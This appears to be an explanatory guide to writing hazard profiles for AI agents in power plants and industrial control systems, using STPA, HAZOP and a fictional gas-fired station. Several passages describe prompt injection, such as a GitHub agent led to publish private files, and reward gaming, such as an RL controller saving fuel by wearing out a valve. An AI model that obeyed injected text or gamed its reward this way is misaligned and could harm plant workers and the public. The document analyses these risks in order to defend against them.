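# Hazard profiles for AI agents in energy and industrial control systems

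## What operational technology is and what a hazard profile is for

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. It runs power stations, refineries and water works, as well as the heating and door locks in office blocks. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process. It consists of sensors, controllers, operator screens and networks. Companies are now adding AI to these systems, including AI agents, which are programs that use a trained model to choose and take actions towards a goal. A hazard profile is a structured record of how such an agent could cause harm in one kind of workplace, what safeguards exist against that harm, and how much the operators may therefore let the agent do.

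*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. When a model fails at a bank, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, but when an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, people may lose power or water. This comparison is an illustration and isn't based on a count of incidents, but it reflects how OT works, as a single control loop shows.

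### One control loop

A control loop consists of sensors, a controller, actuators (valves, breakers, switches, motors) and the signals that pass between them, according to *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In a gas-fired power station, for example, the boiler's steam drum is a steel vessel partly full of water, from which steam flows to the turbine. If the water level falls too low, the boiler tubes can run dry and overheat. If it rises too high, the steam can carry water into the turbine and damage it. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, often a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small, rugged industrial computer. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint, the level it has to maintain, and turns the difference, called the error, into a command to the feedwater valve.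 The valve moves, the level changes, and the cycle repeats with a new reading.

Many controllers do the middle step with a formula known as PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

valve command = Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

Here e is the error and the three K values are constants that engineers tune. The first term responds to the current error, the second to error that has persisted, and the third to how fast the error is changing. If the setpoint is 500 mm, the reading is 460 mm and Kp is 0.1 percentage points of valve opening per millimetre, the first term alone opens the valve by 4 percentage points.

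Control loops can also be nested. On a steam drum, the level controller often passes a setpoint to a second controller, which adjusts the valve to hold the flow of feedwater at that setpoint. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Operators watch the loops on a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen from which they can also change setpoints, tuning constants and the control algorithm. An AI agent with full access to that screen can make the same changes. It could cause harm without commanding the valve directly, because the controller will bring the drum level to a wrong setpoint as accurately as to a right one.

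### From one loop to a whole plant

A power station has many control loops. Within one site, a distributed control system (DCS) usually coordinates them. Its supervisory controller sends setpoints to local controllers around the plant and collects their data. Refineries and chemical works also run this way.

Operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) when equipment is spread over a region, as on a grid or a pipeline. A control centre polls distant field sites over radio, cable or satellite, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and can send back new setpoints. PLCs handle local control in both SCADA and DCS setups. A power station is run by a DCS, which has to exchange data with the grid's SCADA system so that output matches demand.

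Engineers commonly sort this equipment into levels using the Purdue model, with the physical process at the bottom and the company's business systems at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, gives examples of established and potential AI uses at each level.

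| Purdue level | What sits there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Readings that serve as training data for predictive models |
| 1: Local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units (their counterparts at distant sites) | A small pre-trained model in the controller that spots anomalies or balances load |
| 2: Local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | A model that looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
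| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings), production management systems | Predicting when a machine needs maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business | Office IT | Agents and language models that improve workflows; threat detection across OT and IT data |

Most of the AI in the lower rows predicts, classifies or advises. CISA places language models mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This offers limited reassurance, because a level describes only where software is installed. A maintenance assistant on the business network can still affect a pump if it writes the work order that a technician follows, or if it holds a password that works two levels down.

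### Why a plant is not an office network

According to NIST, logic that executes in OT directly affects the physical world and can harm people, equipment and the environment. Most of the other differences between OT and IT follow from this one. Users can usually restore an earlier version of a spreadsheet that an agent has damaged. If an agent changes a boiler's setpoint, an operator can re-enter the previous value within seconds, but tubes that overheated in the meantime stay damaged.

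OT also differs from office systems in timing. Office systems need to move a lot of data and can tolerate some delay. OT typically moves less data, but some of its responses must always arrive on time. Each installation has its own tolerance for delay and for jitter, which is variation in delay. Software that usually answers in two seconds but occasionally takes twenty may be useless for controlling the water level in a boiler drum, even if it works well for drafting a report.

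Many industrial processes run continuously, and owners have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. NIST warns that the ordinary IT remedy of rebooting a component is usually unacceptable. Cutting off a misbehaving AI agent, the obvious precaution on a business network, itself disturbs a plant if the agent is controlling a loop at the time, so somebody has to work out beforehand what will take over.

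Office security gives great weight to confidentiality (keeping data from people who should not see it). In OT, integrity (readings and commands are correct and nobody has tampered with them) and availability (the system keeps working) typically come before confidentiality, and safety overrides all three. According to NIST, a security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

OT equipment also stays in service longer than office components, often for 10 to 15 years and sometimes more, compared with three to five. Many older devices have no encryption, password protection or error log. Without a log, investigators may be unable to tell whether a bad command came from the agent or the human operator. The owner also can't update a device right away, because the vendor and the plant both need to test a patch thoroughly before anyone installs it.

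Isolation used to compensate for some of this, because early OT ran on its own hardware and protocols, away from other networks. Owners have since adopted standard computers and network protocols and added remote access, which gives an agent the data it needs but also gives intruders a way in. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft fourth revision announced on 21 September, was open for comment until 30 November. The announcement's list of changes does not mention AI, but it includes cloud connections, network monitoring and "zero trust" design, in which no user or device counts as safe merely because it is inside the network.

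### Two kinds of agent

CISA defines AI agents as software that can process data, make decisions and start actions on its own. This definition covers two technologies that have little in common once connected to a plant.

A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Engineers write a reward, a number that scores each result, and training searches for the policy (the rule that turns readings into actions) with the highest expected total:

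maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r is the reward at each step, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the steam drum, the reward might rise as fuel use falls and drop as the level moves away from its setpoint. The controller isn't penalized for anything the engineers leave out of the reward, so if they omit valve wear, training may well settle on a policy that saves fuel by wearing out the valve. The simulator is a second source of error because the real plant changes. Pipes foul, fuel quality varies, and pumps are replaced, but the policy keeps producing outputs suited to the old plant, with no sign of lower confidence. CISA lists this loss of accuracy as model drift.

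A language-model agent works from text such as alarms, work orders and manuals. It acts through the tools its owner has connected, which might include search, a ticket system or a command line on an engineering workstation. Because it works from text, it may misread a work order, confuse two pumps with similar labels, or follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document (prompt injection). Developers also usually build some randomness into these models, as CISA notes, so an agent can respond differently to the same alarm at different times.

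Trained control policies and language models tend to fail differently. A control policy can be small enough to run inside a fast loop, where its typical error would be a somewhat wrong number repeated every cycle. A language model is generally too slow for that and works above the loops, but it can take a much wider range of actions, so one wrong step could be almost anything its permissions allow. Testing a control policy against ten thousand simulated disturbances doesn't show how a language model handles a misleading maintenance note. Some sites may well combine them, with a language-model agent choosing setpoints for a trained control policy, and those sites need to record both sets of hazards.

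### NIST's framework and its unfinished profile

The main official attempt to set out what would make AI trustworthy in such places is American and still in progress. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI. The framework is deliberately general, so NIST also writes profiles that apply it to a particular technology or field. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 is the earlier example. It helps organisations identify the risks specific to generative AI and proposes actions to address them. NIST is now revising the framework.

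On 7 April 2026 NIST announced a profile for critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, set out in two pages what it should do. It is to steer operators towards specific risk management practices, and then help them tell developers and suppliers what they require. Among the stringent needs that the profile will address are four properties:

- Deterministic behaviour: the same inputs give the same output.
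- Explainability: people can find out why the system did what it did.
- Graceful degradation: when conditions worsen, the system loses function in steps. NIST's OT guide has an example, in which a plant moves from full automation to an emergency mode with operators more involved, and then to manual operation.
- Fail-safe operation: a failure leaves the equipment in a safe state, as when a fuel valve springs shut on losing power.

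The profile is also meant to support rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and to emphasize resistance to deliberate attack at every stage of a system's life.

Sheh and Stanley give eight example uses, each with a feature that would make it more trustworthy. They mention agents in only one, where agents respond autonomously to cybersecurity incidents within tested guardrails. The others are plant monitoring hardened against hostile input; diagnostic assistants that give a traceable rationale; physics-based systems that predict and maintain stability; robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems; digital twins (running simulations of real equipment) that manage data centres in an emergency without overloading the local utility; optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert their supervisors; and compliance monitoring with a human in the loop. In a power station,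 the optimisation and stability systems are closest to the physical process.

Determinism will be the hardest requirement to meet. A language model with built-in randomness does not meet it as normally configured. Developers can reduce the randomness, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong. The example of robots and vehicles suggests a more practical reading, in which the fail-safe controller is deterministic and the AI need not be. The concept note does not settle whether the finished profile will apply this reading generally. If it does, a plant could use an unpredictable model as long as something predictable limits what reaches the equipment.

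Nothing later has settled it either. No public draft of the profile appears to have come out by early December 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, still listed the concept note when NIST last changed the page on 30 September. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports an executive order of 29 September telling US agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI, which explains the page's title. Some doubt remains about the draft because NIST promises, on its *Concept Note* page, to send significant announcements through a mailing list, where working material could circulate before the public sees it.

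An operator today has a general AI framework, a detailed guide to OT security and the joint government guidance on AI in OT. NIST has also published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which is not specific to any sector. But the operator has no NIST profile for AI in critical infrastructure as a whole, or for AI in energy or industrial control. Banks are better served because the OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, has published a framework for examining their use of AI, with illustrative risk tiers for agents.

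Even a finished NIST profile would leave much of the work to each site. *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists energy, water and transportation among the sectors the profile will address. The US government counts sixteen critical sectors in all, from dams to financial services. A station manager could learn from such a broad profile to demand fail-safe operation, but not which valve has to close or how many seconds the operators have before the drum runs dry. A hazard profile needs that level of detail, with one entry for each hazard, and its writers first need to know what the agent can change.

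## Listing what the agent can change and setting up the record

The first step is to list the agent's functions, the separate jobs it does at the site. A list of AI products would be quicker to compile but would show little about hazards, because one product can do several jobs and its supplier may replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. For example, a power station might use one language-model assistant both to sort alarms and to schedule pump repairs. These jobs affect different equipment through different people. A mistake in sorting alarms could matter within minutes, while a mistake in scheduling repairs might go unnoticed for weeks.

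The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method, takes the same approach to drawing any control system. It labels a box on an aircraft diagram "Autobrake Controller" rather than "Single Board Computer", and an arrow "Open/close valves" rather than "Commands".

The first list will probably be incomplete. Vendors increasingly build AI into OT devices, as CISA notes, so a site could gain an AI function by replacing an old instrument. Some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises owners to negotiate contracts that make vendors disclose such features, and to keep an inventory of AI components and anything that relies on them.

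For each function, the profile's writers then trace the path to the process, which is the chain of systems and people through which the agent's output can change physical equipment. They start with an output, such as a number, a message or a database record, and ask who or what uses it. They repeat the question until they reach a valve or a breaker, or until the output has no further use. They also need to trace everything the agent's account permits it to do, which is often more than its job requires.

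Tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on GitHub, a service where programmers store code, in which injected instructions caused an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Someone making an inventory of the agent's tools could easily have missed this hazard by assessing reading and publishing separately.

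Finally, the writers note each function's present authority level:

- Read: the agent collects plant data and reports on it, but recommends no action.
- Advise: the agent recommends an action, and a person carries it out.
- Act after approval: a person approves the action, and the agent's software carries it out.
- Act within fixed limits: the agent acts alone, inside bounds that engineers have set.
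- Act without such limits.

This is only a record of how things stand, since nobody can judge whether a level is acceptable before rating the hazards.

### The example site

The example site is a fictional 400 MW gas-fired power station with a 100 MW battery beside it. The battery stores electricity that the site can sell later or use to help steady the grid. AI agents perform five functions there. All the details in this table are assumed.

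| Function | Type of agent | Path to the process | Present authority level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Adjusting boiler setpoints | Reinforcement learning | Agent → distributed control system → local controllers → valves | Act within fixed limits |
| B: Dispatching the battery | Reinforcement learning | Agent → battery controller → power converters → grid | Act within fixed limits |
| C: Sorting alarms and drafting bypass requests | Language model | Ranked alarms → operator → equipment; draft request → shift supervisor → technician → interlock | Advise |
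| D: Diagnosing turbine faults off site, for the turbine's vendor | Language model | Report → vendor's engineer → remote connection → turbine controller | Read |
| E: Planning maintenance | Language model | Work order → planner's approval → technician → equipment | Act after approval |

In function C, a bypass is the deliberate, temporary disabling of an interlock or other protective device. Technicians sometimes need one to test a sensor without shutting down the plant.

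### How an advisory agent can still act

According to the last column, only functions A and B can move equipment without a person involved. The third column is more concerning because it shows several ways that advice can reach the equipment.

In the simplest case, an operator follows the agent's output. Suppose function C ranks a burst of alarms and puts a low-water alarm near the bottom. The operator works down the list and reaches that alarm too late. The agent issued no command, but its ranking determined what the operator did and when.

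A work order is a second route. If function E writes the wrong pump number and the planner approves the order without checking the plant drawing, a technician may isolate the pump that is feeding the boiler. The planner would have approved the action after seeing only the agent's description of it.

The third route, a shared database, may involve no person. Suppose function E records in the maintenance database that a standby feedwater pump is ready for use when it is still in pieces. Function A reads that record and chooses boiler setpoints that are safe only with a standby pump available. A reviewer who looked at either function alone would find nothing wrong with it, but together they give a planning assistant a way to affect the boiler that no one approved.

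Leveson and Thomas count such indirect influence as control, as when managers set priorities or airlines issue operating procedures. They point out that control doesn't require obedience. A pilot may refuse an instruction from air traffic control, but the controller still belongs on the diagram. Likewise, an operator's freedom to reject advice doesn't remove the path. The profile's writers also don't need to argue for long about whether a database record is a command or information. Leveson and Thomas say that misclassifying one rarely affects the results much, because their method checks for missing or late information as well as missing or late commands.

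A sensible limit is to list only the paths that end in a change to equipment or to a safeguard. Without a limit the list would be endless, since even a weather forecast influences operators. At each step, the writers can note whether the person or system passing along the output has separate information to check it against. A planner with a plant drawing can check the agent's work orders, but approval is close to a formality when a planner signs forty orders in a morning and relies only on what the agent reports. Doshi and colleagues cite research showing that people who receive too many confirmation requests become habituated to them.

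### The eleven fields of an entry

Once they have the paths, the writers can open an entry for each hazard. One function may need several entries.

| Field | What it holds | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job the agent is doing | The same agent may be harmless in another job |
| Path to the process | The systems and people between output and equipment | Shows where someone could stop a wrong output |
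| Plant state | Normal running, start-up, shutdown, emergency or maintenance | An action can be safe in one state and dangerous in another |
| Unsafe action | What the agent does or fails to do, with likely causes | Gives engineers something specific to prevent |
| Consequence | The damage, injury or loss of supply that could follow | Separates nuisances from disasters |
| Time to harm | The time from the wrong action to damage if nothing intervenes | Shows whether a person could react in time |
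| Safeguards | Whatever would stop the harm, with independent safeguards marked | A safeguard that uses the agent's data may fail along with the agent |
| Rating | How serious the hazard is, given the fields above | Lets the site deal with the worst hazards first |
| Authority limit | The highest authority level the hazard allows | Turns the analysis into a rule |
| Test evidence | The tests engineers ran and their results | Separates safeguards that work from those people assume will work |
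| Review trigger | The events that reopen the entry | Plants and models both change |

Plant state played a large part in the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes how operators were restarting a reactor after a short maintenance stop. Engineers had configured the automatic control system for normal operation, so it gave little or no help during start-up, when the operators most needed it. The safety devices worked as designed, but one of them trapped gas in the reactor when it closed the route to the flare (which burns off waste gas) to keep liquid out. An entry that listed this device as a safeguard without naming the plant state would have been misleading.

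Time to harm and safeguards also depend on each other. If we assume that the boiler drum could run low in two minutes and that an operator needs five to notice and respond, the operator isn't a safeguard against that hazard, however well trained.

Moerdijk is also a good reason to include the review trigger. The designers believed that the reactor's catalyst could not react with the chemical used to warm it, and early tests had supported this. The catalyst's composition then changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. A trigger such as "any change of catalyst" would have prompted a review of that belief. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), a literature review, identifies the same weakness in conventional hazard studies, which teams carry out periodically and file as documents while the risk keeps changing. For an AI agent,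 the triggers would include a new model version, a new tool and a change to the equipment the agent learned to control.

### Finding hazards with STPA

The writers can find hazards for the entries with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. STPA suits agents because it can find hazards that arise without any component failing. The handbook gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose sensors and software worked as designed. The landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

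An STPA team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous conditions that lead to them. It then draws the control structure, showing who or what commands each part of the process and what information comes back. Next, it looks for unsafe control actions, and finally for scenarios that could cause them.

For function A, the losses might be an injury, a wrecked boiler or turbine, and an interruption to supply. One hazardous condition is a steam drum water level outside its safe range. The control structure runs from the agent through the distributed control system to the level controller and the feedwater valve, and readings return the other way. The team asks four questions about one control action, changing the drum-level setpoint. The answers below assume a simplified boiler.

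1. Could leaving the action out be unsafe? Water in the drum swells as it starts to boil, so the level has to start lower. If the agent fails to lower the setpoint during start-up, water may spill over into the steam pipes.
2. Could giving it be unsafe? The agent might lower the setpoint at full load while only one feedwater pump is available. The drum then holds less water in reserve, and the tubes run dry sooner if that pump stops. The size or direction of a change can also be wrong, as when the agent lowers the setpoint by 100 mm instead of 10, or raises it.
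3. Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? The agent might restore the normal setpoint before the swelling is over. It might also lower the setpoint first and call for the second pump afterwards, when the procedure requires the pump first.
4. Could it last too long or stop too soon? This question applies only to continuous actions, and a single setpoint change has no duration. If the agent moves the setpoint gradually, however, it could stop halfway or carry on past the target.

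Leveson and Thomas say these four categories are provably complete, meaning a control action can't be unsafe in any other way. A team can still overlook a case within a category.

Each answer has to include the context, as in "The agent lowers the setpoint at full load while only one feedwater pump is available." "The agent lowers the setpoint" is not a useful finding on its own, because lowering the setpoint is usually fine. The context must describe the true state of the plant. If the agent wrongly believes that two pumps are available, that belief is a cause and belongs in the search for scenarios.

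The method also assumes the worst case. Leveson and Thomas would keep the second answer even though most boilers have an automatic trip that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. The trip might fail or act too late, and the agent should not rely on it anyway. The trip goes in the safeguards field. The team can then restate the finding as a rule that the agent must not lower the drum-level setpoint at full load while only one feedwater pump is available. Engineers can test that rule and program a separate device to enforce it.

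### HAZOP, and the causes peculiar to agents

Process plants mostly use an older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the international guide to it. A team of specialists examines one section of the plant at a time, usually using a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the pipes, vessels, valves and sensors. The team picks a parameter such as flow, pressure or level and combines it with guide words such as "more", "less", "none", "reverse" and "other than". For the steam drum, "less" and "level" make "low level". The team lists the possible causes and consequences of a low level and judges whether the existing protections are adequate. It recommends changes where they aren't, then moves on to the next guide word.

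HAZOP starts from the equipment, which makes it good at filling in the consequence and safeguards fields. The team considers an agent only if someone thinks of it as a cause of the low level. STPA starts from the controller, so the team considers the agent from the beginning, but it still needs process engineers to say what a low level would do to the tubes.

The two methods also differ in how well they identify causes typical of AI agents. The examples in the table are assumed.

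| Cause | Example at the site | STPA | HAZOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | C cites an earlier bypass approval that never existed | Partial fit: the team must also ask what the agent supplies when information is missing | No guide word leads there directly |
| Stale data | A uses a level reading that is five minutes old | Good fit: late feedback is a standard cause | Works if the team treats data as something that can arrive "late" |
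| Misread instructions | E confuses pump 2A with pump 2B | Good fit: the controller receives correct information and misinterprets it | "Other than" fits: work on a pump other than the intended one |
| Injected instructions | D obeys a command hidden in a service document | Good fit once the team asks how an attacker could introduce each flaw | No guide word suggests an attacker |

An agent may also pursue its goal beyond the limits its owners intended. STPA can treat this as a flaw in how the agent chooses its actions, while HAZOP tends to show only the resulting deviation.

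Facts that a language model invents are hard to fit even into STPA. The handbook traces a controller's false beliefs to information that was wrong, late, misread or missing, but a language model can produce a false belief even when all its information is correct. CISA warns that a model's plausible fabrications could mislead operators.

Leveson reports a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues that directly compares HAZOP and STPA on a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant, with both automated and human controls. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions for the system. The team missed the need to shut a gas supply valve when a particular reactor tripped, and this contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team later analysed the same design without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. It found the causes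 with less than half as many people and in less than half the time.

According to Leveson, the HAZOP results gave too little attention to missing or unsafe logic in automatic controllers, missing feedback, conflicts between controllers, and operators' false assumptions about the automation. An AI agent could introduce any of these problems. But this is one comparison at one plant, and Leveson co-wrote the STPA handbook, so is not a neutral judge. Leveson also acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. The result supports adding STPA for each agent function at a site that already has a HAZOP, but it is too weak to justify dropping the HAZOP.

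### Letting a language model draft the profile

Hazard studies take a lot of expert time. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a language-model workflow that drafts about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes for experts to review. At an assumed five minutes per row, the review would take almost 17 hours. Whether the draft saves any work depends on how many of its rows are right.

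In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (*Safety Science*, 2026), Lee, Park and colleagues tested this by giving four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini) the same piping and instrumentation diagram and a standard prompt. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with one prepared by experts. The texts looked very similar, and all four models scored above 86% on F1, a measure that combines how much of the output matches the experts' worksheet with how much of that worksheet the output covers.

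The researchers also checked whether the accident scenarios were valid, and only 19% to 37% were. Gemini wrote the most, averaging 34.3 scenarios per worksheet, of which about 6 to 13 would be valid at those rates. A reviewer who judged the worksheet by how closely it resembled a proper HAZOP would have been badly misled.

The models mostly proposed procedures as safeguards. This would be a particular weakness in an agent's hazard profile because, unlike a mechanical relief valve, a procedure such as "operator verifies the level" may depend on the same screen and data that the agent has already got wrong.

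The study used one diagram, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested. In newer work from the car industry, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses drawn from a set of 3,000 industrial cases, all concerning a car that accelerates or applies torque when it shouldn't. The models were nearly perfect at listing who was at risk. Their best score on the causal chain leading to the hazardous event was a poor 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the paper elsewhere describes the narratives as plausible.

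The models also had to rate each case's risk under the car industry's safety standard. The best macro-F1 score, which gives rare and common risk classes equal weight, was 0.261 out of a possible 1. When prompted to reason step by step, the models wrongly put 41.0% of safety-relevant cases in the class needing no special safety measures, up from 14.9% without that prompting. The test covered cars rather than power stations, and a model might do better with a good description of the plant, but these results don't support letting a language model fill in the rating field. CISA goes further and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

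*Safety analysis in the era of large language models* applied STPA with ChatGPT to a car's emergency brake and to a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was too unreliable without human help, but the study concluded that a carefully designed collaboration between people and ChatGPT could outperform human experts.

Engineers may find considerably fewer hazards if they start from a model's draft. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that they tend to search within the draft's categories, spend most of their effort checking its contents (Siddique estimates 60 to 70%), and come to doubt hazards missing from the draft. Their managers also allow them less time after seeing a draft produced in minutes. Siddique treats these four effects as multiplying, so if each left engineers with an assumed 80% of their ability to find hazards, together they would leave 41%. The argument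 is theoretical, but it draws on well-established research into how people defer to automation.

Siddique's theory suggests having the engineers write their own list first and then asking the model what is missing. This loses much of the time saving, but it's probably worth it for a station with five functions, where the whole profile may run to a few dozen entries and a missed hazard could wreck a boiler. The model can still format the entries and check them against standards without much risk of steering the engineers' thinking.

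A site that uses a model in this way needs to record how it was used. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the hazard-analysis tool itself and finds unsafe actions, including unlogged model calls, results attributed to the wrong model version, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The example site would therefore store the model's version, its prompts and the exact plant description with the profile, so that an engineer can later find out where an entry came from.

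## Recording process control hazards

Function A could lower the drum-level setpoint at full load while only one feedwater pump is available. Operators may not notice the mistake at first, because the boiler keeps making steam and their screen shows the level at its target. The entry has to explain how this apparently normal operation could lead to burst tubes, and how quickly.

### How a wrong setpoint becomes damage

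Control loops affect each other, so the damage may appear a long way from the setpoint that caused it. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a chemical plant in which a reactor feeds a distillation column. In one run they made the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low and left the fault in place. The plant shut down just over three hours later because too much liquid had collected at the bottom of the column. When they stopped the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column, the plant shut down in seven minutes. Hazards in a single plant can therefore differ in speed by a factor of more than 25, so each entry needs its own time to harm.

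Loops also take time to respond. The eight in that simulation took between 8 and 33 minutes to settle after a setpoint change. If an agent lowers a setpoint, sees little effect after five minutes and lowers it again, the plant will undergo two reductions when it needed only one.

Restoring the old setpoint doesn't remove the energy already in the equipment. A running boiler contains tonnes of water far above 100 °C, kept liquid only by pressure, and its heavy steel stays hot after the burners go out. So steam keeps leaving the drum for a while whatever the agent does next.

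Sensor readings can also drift from the true level. If the drum's sensor drifts 50 mm high (an assumed figure), the controller holds the water 50 mm too low while the screen shows it on target. The agent, the controller and the operator all use the same sensor, so they all get the same wrong reading.

A reinforcement-learning agent can also encounter conditions that its simulator never produced. If engineers trained function A at loads between 60% and 100%, always with a second pump available, then full load with one pump is new to it, even though the plant has not changed since training. The policy's output does not reveal the problem, just as it does not when a plant drifts away from its simulator.

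### A false level reading at Texas City

Several of these mechanisms contributed to the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180. No AI was involved. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, describes how operators restarted a 52-metre distillation tower after a maintenance outage and pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without taking any out.

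The tower's level transmitter covered only a short span near the bottom. It worked by buoyancy, so once it was fully submerged, its output depended on the liquid's density, which fell as the tower warmed. Between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. the reading dropped from 97% to 79% while the tower filled. At 1:04 p.m. the screen showed 2.4 metres of liquid, but the true level was 48 metres.

The operator at the control board believed the reading, partly because, in that operator's experience, the level normally dropped as the tower heated up. The backup high-level alarm never sounded, and residue had made the sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye) unreadable for years.

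The control system had evidence that something was wrong. At 10:10 a.m. about 20,000 barrels a day were flowing in, and a faulty meter showed 4,100 flowing out. Even on those figures the tower was gaining some 2,000 barrels every three hours, so its level could not have been falling. But the operator's screen showed the flow out of the unit and not the flow in, so nobody saw the two side by side.

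By 1:02 p.m. the operators had opened the outlet far enough for outflow to match inflow, but it was too late to prevent an overflow. The amount of liquid in the tower soon began to fall, but the level at the top kept rising because the contents were still heating up and expanding. The hot liquid leaving the bottom added to the heating by warming the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. At 1:14 p.m. the tower overflowed into the pipe at its top. Relief valves opened, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour cloud ignited, most likely from an idling pickup truck.

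An AI agent reading the same instruments would have received the same false level reading. Training on the refinery's history would have given little protection. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, most of the unit's 19 start-ups in the previous five years had departed from the written procedures. A model trained on those records would have learned the departures as normal practice. An agent could have done better by continuously comparing inflow with outflow, which is easy for software though tedious for a person, provided its designers had included that check.

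Investigators concluded in 2005 that the refinery should not have started the tower while the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were malfunctioning (*CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*, Oil & Gas Journal). A site can apply the same rule to an agent by switching off function A whenever the drum-level instruments have a known fault.

### How long function A leaves for a person

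The time to harm for function A takes one division:

time to low-level trip = water above the trip level ÷ (steam leaving − feedwater entering)

In this example, steam leaves the drum at 5 tonnes a minute at full load, and the drum holds 5 tonnes of water above the level at which an automatic trip cuts off the fuel. Normally 5 tonnes of feedwater enter each minute and the level holds steady. If feedwater falls 20% short, the drum loses 1 tonne a minute and the water reaches the trip level in 5 minutes. If feedwater stops, the water reaches that level in 1 minute.

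This is the time to the trip, and the tubes would overheat somewhat later. The trip is still the better end point, because after it no one can correct the problem by ordinary control. The writers should keep the interval between the trip and overheating as a safety margin and shouldn't count it as time available to respond.

In this example, the agent's data are 30 seconds old, the agent needs 20 seconds to compute a new setpoint, and an operator needs 3 minutes to read, check and approve the proposal.

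| (All figures assumed) | 20% feedwater shortfall | Total loss of feedwater |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss of water | 1 tonne a minute | 5 tonnes a minute |
| Time to low-level trip | 5 min | 1 min |
| Data age plus model time | 50 s | 50 s |
| Time left if the agent acts alone | 4 min 10 s | 10 s |
| Time left if an operator must approve | 1 min 10 s | None: approval comes 2 min 50 s after the trip |

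With a 20% shortfall, human approval is possible but leaves little margin. The remaining 70 seconds must also cover the time the valve and water take to respond, and an operator who spends a minute on another alarm uses nearly all of it. Approval stops being possible at a shortfall of about 26%, where the reserve lasts only as long as the whole procedure, 3 minutes 50 seconds.

Approval is useless as a safeguard in a total loss, and ten seconds is hardly enough even for the agent alone. The site therefore needs a faster safeguard, such as a standby pump that starts automatically.

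Lowering the setpoint uses up time that anyone, including the agent, would need to correct a fault, as the same calculation shows. If the lower level leaves 4 tonnes above the trip instead of 5, a 20% shortfall reaches the trip in 4 minutes, which leaves 10 seconds after approval. A total loss reaches it in 48 seconds, less than the 50 seconds the agent itself needs.

When steam pressure in a boiler drum drops suddenly, bubbles in the water expand and the level rises briefly even though the drum is losing water. The first level readings after a disturbance may therefore move in the opposite direction to the amount of water in the drum, and an agent that responds to them will cut the feedwater just when the boiler needs more.

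Operator approval can still work for changes that the agent proposes while the boiler is steady. There is no emergency to respond to, so an operator who takes ten minutes to reject a lower setpoint loses a little efficiency at most. Approval fails when the agent is responding to trouble that is already under way. A site could reasonably require approval for changes during steady operation and rely on automatic equipment for emergencies.

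### Reinforcement learning at a working gas plant

Agents like those in function A already run part of a large plant. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced in October 2025 that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In this kind of process, a liquid solvent called an amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas. Steam then heats the amine to release these gases so that the plant can reuse the solvent.

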